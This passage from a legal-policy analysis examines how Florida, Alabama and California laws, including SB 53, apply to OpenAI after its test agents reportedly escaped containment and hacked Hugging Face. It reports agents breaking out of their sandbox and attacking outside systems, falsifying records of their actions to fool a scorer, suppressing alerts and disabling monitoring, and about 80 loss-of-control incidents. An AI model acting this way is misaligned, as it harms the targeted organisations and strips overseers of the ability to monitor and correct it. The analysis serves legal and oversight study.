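The argument about benefits depends on which practice the state challenges. If it challenges hacking tests in general, OpenAI has a good answer, because a company that knows what its models can do is better able to prevent serious attacks. If it challenges the weak containment, OpenAI would have to explain how that benefited consumers. OpenAI is now building more isolated test environments, which suggests that better containment was possible. Courts often refuse to treat later repairs as proof of fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but they may allow this evidence if a company denies that the repairs were feasible.

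Consumer protection law covers a harmful practice only if it takes place in trade or commerce. Florida law defines this as "advertising, soliciting, providing, offering, or distributing" a good, a service or another thing of value. An internal test of a research prototype is none of these, so a state would have to argue that testing is part of how OpenAI makes the products it sells. That argument is plausible for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but strained for the prototype.

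The nearest precedent is *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). Hackers broke into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. They stole payment card information from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, used easily guessed passwords and failed to use basic protections such as firewalls. Wyndham argued that poor security was not an unfair practice and that it had no fair notice of the standard it had to meet.

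A federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It judged unfairness by weighing the likelihood and size of the harm under the company's existing security against the cost of better security. The court thought Wyndham had fair notice that its security might fail this test, especially after the second attack.

The decision helps the states because Wyndham, like OpenAI, did not intend the harm. OpenAI's position is worse in one respect, because its own agents carried out the attack, while outside criminals attacked Wyndham. The missed warnings at OpenAI also resemble Wyndham's earlier break-ins. But Wyndham's customers had given the company their card numbers and suffered financial harm, so the consumer injury was obvious. The court also decided only whether the FTC's case could go ahead, and Wyndham settled later that year without paying a penalty or any court finding that its security had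 been unfair.

### Florida's lawsuit

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, six weeks before the intrusion. He filed in Highlands County and alleged that ChatGPT had thousands of users there and millions across the state.

Four of the ten counts fall under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. In them, Florida accuses OpenAI of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Most of the complaint concerns harm to people who used ChatGPT or to their victims. Florida alleges, for example, that ChatGPT explained to a student how to operate a handgun, minutes before a shooting at Florida State University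 that killed two people.

Florida's allegations about testing focus on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. According to the Florida Attorney General, OpenAI moved the launch forward to the day before Google planned to release a competing model. The state says OpenAI replaced months of safety testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. The team that assessed catastrophic risks later conceded that the process had been "squeezed". Florida also alleges that Altman told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when it had not approved all of them.

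Florida took most of its allegations from news articles and interviews with former employees. To prove them, it would need internal records or sworn testimony, which a lawsuit allows it to demand.

Florida uses the testing allegations in several counts, arguing that offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" is unfair, that falsely representing ChatGPT as adequately tested is deceptive, and that failing to test it adequately is negligent. It also connects the rushed test to harm by alleging that several people who died after long conversations with ChatGPT were using GPT-4o. Alabama has no such connection for the July test. A poor test before a release can harm consumers when the product reaches them, but OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype.

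The deception claim about testing still has a gap, because the marketing that Florida quotes is about ChatGPT's general safety and abilities. The closest thing to a specific promise about tests is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on catastrophic risks, which Florida alleges required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI could reply that it rated GPT-4o only medium risk. The framework also mainly covered dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so following it more carefully might not have caught a chatbot's bad advice to a suicidal teenager.

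OpenAI first responded by moving the case to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, as Breckenridge (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. Florida had tried to prevent this by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims, although its count about children's data uses a federal privacy law as the standard. *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the state called OpenAI's arguments for federal court "frivolous" and "preposterous". A federal judge returned the case to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026), a decision that settled only where the case would continue.

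OpenAI may defend itself with arguments it has made in other cases. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports on three private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. In those cases, OpenAI argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT cannot be a defective product because it is not a product. If a court agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, Florida's defective design and failure to warn counts would be at serious risk of failing. The deception count would probably survive, because the consumer protection act covers services as well as goods.

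### The request to stop new models

Florida brought the Hugging Face intrusion into its lawsuit on 28 September, when it asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and prohibit the company from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, the state cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites.

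Florida has asked for an order halting ChatGPT development unless a third party provides guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The headline of Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, omits that condition. The request goes much further than the August letter. There appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

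Florida argued that OpenAI's leaders had endorsed this kind of restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," its lawyers wrote, according to Stan. This argument probably won't carry much legal weight, because a company that calls for new rules has not admitted to breaking an existing one, and it may want rules that apply to its competitors too.

A party seeking a temporary injunction normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. States sometimes have to show less. Florida's act allows the attorney general to sue someone who is "likely to violate" it, and some courts relax the irreparable harm requirement when a statute specifically authorizes the state to seek an injunction. But Iowa could not show irreparable harm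 in its case against TikTok.

A more serious difficulty is that the order has to fit the violation. Florida's June complaint is about a product that Floridians use, and its list of final remedies does not specifically include limits on developing new models. The state could rely on its general request for an order against all practices it calls unlawful, including offering ChatGPT without adequate safety testing. But a judge who accepted that argument could still decide to restrict only what OpenAI offers in Florida. OpenAI does much of its development in California, and a county court in Florida may be reluctant to supervise that work.

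The order would also have to be specific enough for OpenAI to know how to obey it. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonable" data security program, because the order did not explain what the company had to do. A Florida state court does not have to follow that decision, but the phrase "independent safety guardrails" raises the same problem. The judge would need to decide who counts as independent, what they should check and what level of safety is enough.

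A court would be more likely to grant a narrower order, such as one prohibiting OpenAI from running hacking tests on any system with a route to the internet until an outside expert had checked the containment. The state would still need a legal claim that covers the test, and OpenAI would argue that the order isn't urgent because it has already paused ExploitGym. Courts are often skeptical of that argument when a company is free to resume, as OpenAI is.

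### How penalties add up

The Florida Attorney General is asking for civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under the statute, a violation is willful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total therefore depends mostly on what a court counts as one violation.

Suppose a court found that OpenAI had published one false statement about its testing on its website for a year. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has "millions" of users in the state, including "tens of thousands" under 13. The table uses two million and 20,000, which are the smallest round numbers that fit those descriptions.

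| What counts as a violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| The statement itself | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each day it stayed online | 365 | $3.65 million |
| Each Florida user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each Florida user | 2,000,000 | $20 billion |

The conduct is the same in every row, but the maximum penalty ranges from less than a lawyer might charge for a few days' work to $20 billion, a large sum even for OpenAI. A court would be unlikely to impose that much for one web page, because judges can set penalties below the maximum and the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. Florida would also have to justify counting people who never saw the statement.

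The number of violations counted can greatly affect the penalty. In 2022, a California appeals court reduced Johnson & Johnson's penalty over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants from about $344 million to $302 million. The court removed the violations based on sales conversations because the state had no evidence of what the company's representatives had said in them. New Mexico's consumer protection act allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the jury that ordered Meta to pay $375 million must have counted at least 75,000 violations if it applied that limit.

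Violations would be even harder to count in an unfairness claim about the July test. A state could treat the test as one violation, or try to count each of the roughly 700 agents or the 17,600 recorded actions. At Florida's rate of $10,000 per violation, the maximum penalty would be $10,000, about $7 million or $176 million, respectively. The agents' actions are a poor unit because software can take thousands of small steps to do something a person would regard as a single act.

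### Data security, computer crime and public nuisance

Other general state laws seem to fit a hacking incident better, but each has a requirement that makes it hard to use against OpenAI.

**Data breach and data security.** Every state requires companies to tell residents when someone takes certain personal information about them. Alabama was the last to pass such a law, in 2018, and its law also requires companies to protect that information with reasonable security measures. These duties generally apply to the company that holds the data, which in this case was mostly Hugging Face. A breach law could therefore put more obligations on the victim than on the company whose agents broke in.

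OpenAI could still have duties over any personal information the agents exposed from its own systems. Stolen logins may also matter, because Florida's law treats a username or email address as personal information when combined with a password that gives access to an online account. A state would need to know whose credentials the agents collected. Alabama asked OpenAI to identify every account and credential involved in the intrusion, and OpenAI's response could provide that information.

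Florida's computer crime statute applies to anyone who "willfully, knowingly, and without authorization" accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also punishes intentional access without authorization. Someone who sends an AI agent to break into a system could be causing access under the Florida statute, but the prosecutor would have to prove what that person knew, because criminal law does not treat the agent as a person with intentions of its own.

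The most important decision would be resuming hacking tests on 7 July, despite what OpenAI's responders had found two days earlier. An employee who restarted the tests expecting the agents to attack another company might have acted knowingly, but one who believed the fixes had worked would have been careless at most, which is not enough. A person who deliberately avoids the truth can also count as knowing it, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the US Supreme Court required that the person both believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI's published account describes people who failed to connect the warnings, which falls short of that standard.

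Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI began for a different reason. The Florida Attorney General announced in June that prosecutors had opened it after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the Florida State University gunman.

**Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. States have used public nuisance law against polluters and, more recently, against companies that sold opioids. A nuisance claim does not require a consumer, a sale or a false statement, and a court can order the company to stop the nuisance and pay to repair the damage. Florida's lawsuit includes a nuisance count alleging that ChatGPT endangers public health by encouraging violence, self-harm and addiction.

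Courts disagree about how far nuisance law should extend. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law should not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. A test that escapes onto the internet is in some ways closer to a traditional nuisance than a product is, since the harm comes from a dangerous activity the company failed to contain. But breaking into one company's servers mainly violates that company's rights. A state would have a better nuisance claim if agents disrupted something the public depends on, such as a hospital network or the power supply.

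## California's frontier AI law, SB 53

SB 53 requires each large developer to write and publish its own rules for assessing catastrophic risks, and it lets California seek a penalty from a developer that breaks them. The act does not tell developers which tests to run. It covers some risks from models that no customer has used, so California does not have to connect a safety test with consumers, as a state must when it challenges a test under consumer protection law.

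### Which companies and models the act covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the act's text. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

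These definitions apply whether or not the company releases the model. The research prototype responsible for most of the July attack could therefore be a frontier model if its training passed the computing threshold.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

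- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The harms in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI would not qualify either, because each involved only a few people.

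### What developers have to do

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, several of which concern testing. The company must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

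The act sets no minimum standard for most of these subjects. For example, a company must explain its approach to outside evaluation, but the act does not specify how often outsiders must test a model or what they must be allowed to see. The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The new version can legally be weaker than the old one, provided the company meets this publication requirement.

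When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as a release, so OpenAI did not need to publish a transparency report on the July prototype.

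Every three months, a large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This gives the state some information about unreleased models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether they mentioned a danger that later caused harm.

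All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. When an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public, who would include a victim such as Hugging Face, can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

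The act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defense only if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief would not protect a company that had ignored obvious evidence against it.

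Other parts of the act protect certain employees who report dangers and require companies to keep unredacted copies of documents they publish with redactions.

### The penalty

A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the California Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even though some of the duties do.

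As with Florida's statute, the total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If a company ignored a commitment in its framework for thirty days, the maximum could be $1 million if the court counted one violation, or $30 million if it counted one per day. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI.

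The penalty section also does not mention injunctions, so it gives the attorney general no explicit power to ask a court to stop a dangerous test, as the fifteen attorneys general wanted OpenAI to do in August.

### Was the July intrusion a critical safety incident?

If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, when its staff connected its agents with the attack, it had until 4 August to report it. California officials said the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Their position is not a court ruling, and a judge could disagree.

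The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each of them with what happened in July.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), causing death or injury | Agents copied private code and data from Hugging Face | No reported death or injury |
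| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Models evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack | No reported deaths or injuries, and no sign of damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | Agents operated outside the test environment for days | No reported death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents falsified some records of their actions | Whether this was the right kind of deception, whether the exception for evaluations applies, and whether it showed enough added risk |

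The definitions about model weights and loss of control clearly exclude the intrusion because they require "death or bodily injury." Neither definition mentions property damage, so an attack that destroyed a company's computers without hurting anyone would not count under them.

The definition based on catastrophic risk is a little more open to argument because it refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" without stating how large the harm must be. A state could argue that OpenAI's tests created a risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and that the smaller attack on Hugging Face was harm from that risk. But a risk of a billion dollars in damage would normally "materialize" only when damage on that scale occurs. If any smaller harm were enough, the high threshold would do little to limit which incidents companies must report.

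The case for reporting is strongest under the deception definition, which covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the company's controls or monitoring. This definition does not require any injury or damage.

Falsifying records is a better example of deception than breaking out of a test environment through a software flaw, which is not necessarily deceptive. Because the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, a state could argue that those that altered records were trying to deceive what they thought was a form of monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a scorer measures a model's performance and is not a safety control.

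The definition makes an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to get around its controls. Without the exception, a company that tested a model by trying to make it deceive its testers would have to report the behavior it was looking for. The wording is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports. The article says the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI would have trouble claiming the exception, since it says nobody there intended what the agents did.

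The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act does not specify the baseline for measuring that increase. A state would point out that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company for days before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI would reply that breaking into one company to cheat on a test is far less serious than killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. This seems to be the closest question of the three, and a court would probably need expert evidence to answer it.

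A later disclosure raises the same issue with fewer complications. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that a model used deception to disable monitoring, and that this demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

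### Enforcing OpenAI's own framework

Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion, it could face a penalty for failing to follow its frontier AI framework. The requirement that companies follow their own frameworks is potentially the act's most powerful rule on testing, because a company's commitments can go much further than anything the legislature wrote. The rule's usefulness depends on what the company promised and where it made the promise.

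OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its older policy on severe risks, commits the company to safeguards during development for any model that reaches the policy's "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. But the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, says that it is the company's frontier AI framework under California law. It also says that OpenAI will keep using the *Preparedness Framework*, including for practices that go beyond the company's legal obligations.

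The distinction matters because the older policy contains a firmer promise. In it, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). Several safety experts told Nolan that the July models seemed to have reached the Critical level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

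Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the policy, read plainly, covered the July models. He acknowledged that the phrase about severity levels left room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents exploited were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the highest of its three levels of cyber risk in almost the same way, but its section on mitigations does not explicitly promise to halt development at that level. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, and it allows continued development and internal use when the risk is acceptable. A state could argue that this implicitly prohibits continued development when the risk is not acceptable. OpenAI would reply that it never made that promise and that it decides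 what level of risk is acceptable.

The framework also may not have covered the prototype. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is a model circumventing oversight. The California Attorney General could argue that this wording itself violates the act, which requires the framework to address risk from internal use. OpenAI could answer that the act requires only a description of its approach, and that it gave one.

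The missed warnings might support a better claim. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a process in which staff triage, investigate and escalate possible safety incidents. The state could argue that OpenAI did not follow this process in handling the June and July alerts. But OpenAI promised to take these steps "as appropriate", and the detailed procedures are in an internal plan. Without that plan, the attorney general could not show that anyone had broken a specific rule.

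The state could also bring a case under the ban on false statements. If OpenAI told the public that it had dangerous models under control after its staff had seen evidence to the contrary, the state could use that evidence to argue that the statement was unreasonable. It would still have to show that the statement concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, since the act does not cover every claim about security.

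California sued OpenAI over the intrusion in November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state may have relied on the older laws because it wants a court to change how OpenAI operates, and SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

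### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its framework came five months before the intrusion. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that this was the company's first launch of a model treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main hacking tests.

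The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group argued that a breach of the framework would also have violated SB 53 (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

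OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that a High cybersecurity rating triggered these safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

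Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

OpenAI treated its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It assumed the model was highly capable at hacking because it could not rule that out, but it relied on indirect evidence that the model lacked autonomy, which it could not measure directly. This may have been reasonable if the indirect tests were good, but it makes the company's interpretation look convenient.

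Even a sincere misreading might not protect OpenAI if a court agreed with the Midas Project. SB 53's good-faith defense covers statements but not failures to follow a framework. A judge could consider good faith when setting the penalty, since the amount depends on severity. The judge would also have to decide whether to give a company the benefit of the doubt about an ambiguous rule it wrote itself.

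No court or agency appears to have ruled on the allegation by early December 2026. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan reports that Johnston revived the argument after the intrusion, because agents that operated for days seemed to have the autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. This supports his case about the July models but does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

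### Does the act rely too much on the companies?

The Midas Project's criticism goes beyond OpenAI. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the group's argument that companies write their own standards, judge their own compliance and can weaken the standards when they become inconvenient. No independent body checks compliance before a company releases a model. Gallagher also thinks a maximum penalty of $1 million will do little to deter a company valued at $730 billion.

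Gallagher's best evidence comes from Anthropic, which already had a detailed safety policy that included a commitment to pause development if it could not meet certain safety conditions. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document for the law. By Gallagher's account, this document attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its original policy. OpenAI similarly published a separate framework for legal purposes, but kept its older policy in use.

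This suggests that making a company's promises legally binding can discourage it from promising much. More auditing alone would not fix this, since an auditor can easily confirm that a company has followed a vague document. Gallagher compares AI safety with financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, rather than the companies themselves, writes the rules.

The act's weaknesses partly result from political compromise. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, told KQED after the intrusion that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September he was arguing that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, as Pho reports. OpenAI had also asked for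 a stronger law in August, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Supporters of the act argue that lawmakers did not know enough to write detailed technical rules. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Newsom accepted in his 2024 veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. SB 53 was meant to produce some of that evidence.

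*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, makes the fullest case for this approach. It argues that rules written too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting too long could leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies use their technical knowledge to design safeguards and disclose what they find, and government bodies can check their claims. Some of the report's contributors have since joined the institutions involved: one writer went to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

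The Carnegie report also acknowledges that much depends on how California implements the act. The state has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. It also needs more people and organizations that can evaluate models, and it has to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the act's definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can make those changes.

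The need to gather evidence is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but the July intrusion exposed a serious gap in the requirements. If the state's interpretation is right, OpenAI could have kept one of the most informative AI safety incidents to date out of the reporting system. The public learned about it because Hugging Face noticed the attack and both companies chose to publish what they knew. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. A law designed to collect evidence should probably require companies to report serious near misses.

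### AB 1 and SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced several bills that would go further than SB 53. AB 1, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, revises it most directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarizes AB 1 as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The evaluators would work inside the companies, which addresses the complaint that nobody independent can check what developers report. An evaluator with enough access might have noticed the agents' message board in May, although OpenAI's own staff saw it and did not recognize its importance.

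AB 1 would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current level, and so cover more models. It would also count recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk under the act. The bill also covers incident reports, penalties, emergency shutdowns and a new state center for frontier AI.

SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, would limit AI development itself. Companies would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and improving their models' abilities, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also limit the computing power companies can use for recursive self-improvement and let the Office of Emergency Services restrict the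 deployment of frontier models.

Mowshowitz adds that SB 27 would require companies to spend a minimum amount on safety and security and to wait before using new models for AI research. The state could also limit how quickly models' abilities advance. With these powers, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, would become much more like a regulator that grants or withholds permission.

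Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, supports both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27. One OpenAI employee he cites liked AB 1 but worried about limiting AI research to a fixed share of a company's computing power. A company might meet such a limit by reclassifying its work, so the rules would need to define AI research clearly.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills. White reports that Bonta's office is still monitoring whether developers comply with SB 53. The legislature will begin most of its work on the new bills on 4 January 2027. SB 53's narrower duties remain in force until the legislature passes the new bills and the governor signs them.

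## California's investigation of OpenAI and the 2025 restructuring agreement

California Attorney General Rob Bonta can find out how OpenAI tests its models without relying on SB 53. His office can demand records under a general investigation statute. It can also hold OpenAI to an agreement the company signed in 2025, when it wanted the state not to oppose its restructuring. Because OpenAI began as a charity, California and Delaware had a say in the restructuring that no other state had.

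### From investigation to lawsuit

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then the investigation covered incidents involving OpenAI's models in general. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office wanted more details about the models' security and risks. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models.

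Bonta said developers have a legal responsibility to keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks, "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". If he is right, existing law already covers internal tests. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco, so a court may have to decide whether it does.

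The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The state also cites later attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on foreign government databases holding health information. It makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that it has grounds to think they are true but does not yet have to prove them.

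The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Because the number came from OpenAI, the company would have trouble disputing it. But the state's opening summary does not define losing control, and some of the incidents may have been minor. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", a description that makes the others sound comparable.

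At least one of the state's statements conflicts with OpenAI's published account. The state writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI says it found out through its own security alert. This discrepancy matters little to whether the tests were safe, because the alert came only after the attack had ended.

California sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. This law fits a case about an internal test better than the consumer statutes of Alabama and Florida do. It covers unfair practices, which Alabama's act does not, and it applies to business practices generally, so the state does not have to tie the test to a sale or an advertisement. The state can also treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition, so it might be able to use a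 violation of SB 53 to seek an injunction, a remedy SB 53 does not mention.

The penalties could be small, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. It would be much higher if the court counted a violation for every consumer who saw a misleading statement. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports that the state also requests court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, which it probably cares about more than the penalties. Barmann writes that the state wants damages too, but the complaint's title mentions civil penalties, which go to the government, not to victims.

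The state's other claim is public nuisance. California courts have been more receptive to such claims than the Oklahoma court that threw out the opioid judgment. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The court limited their liability to homes built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

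Lead paint was already in those homes, whereas much of the harm California describes has not happened. The state argues that any product or service that depends on a computer or the internet could be at risk, including power grids and hospitals. To win an order preventing such harm, it would need evidence that OpenAI's tests threaten the public at large, and the 80 incidents are its best source of that evidence.

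Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint uses the plural, so the office must have served at least one subpoena besides the one it announced. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this accusation as much prominence as the claims about testing.

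OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged "constructively" with the office, and that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. A court could check the first claim by comparing what the state requested with what OpenAI handed over. The second is a fair complaint about policy but rarely a legal defense, because a state can enforce a law against one company before it pursues others.

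### How a California subpoena works
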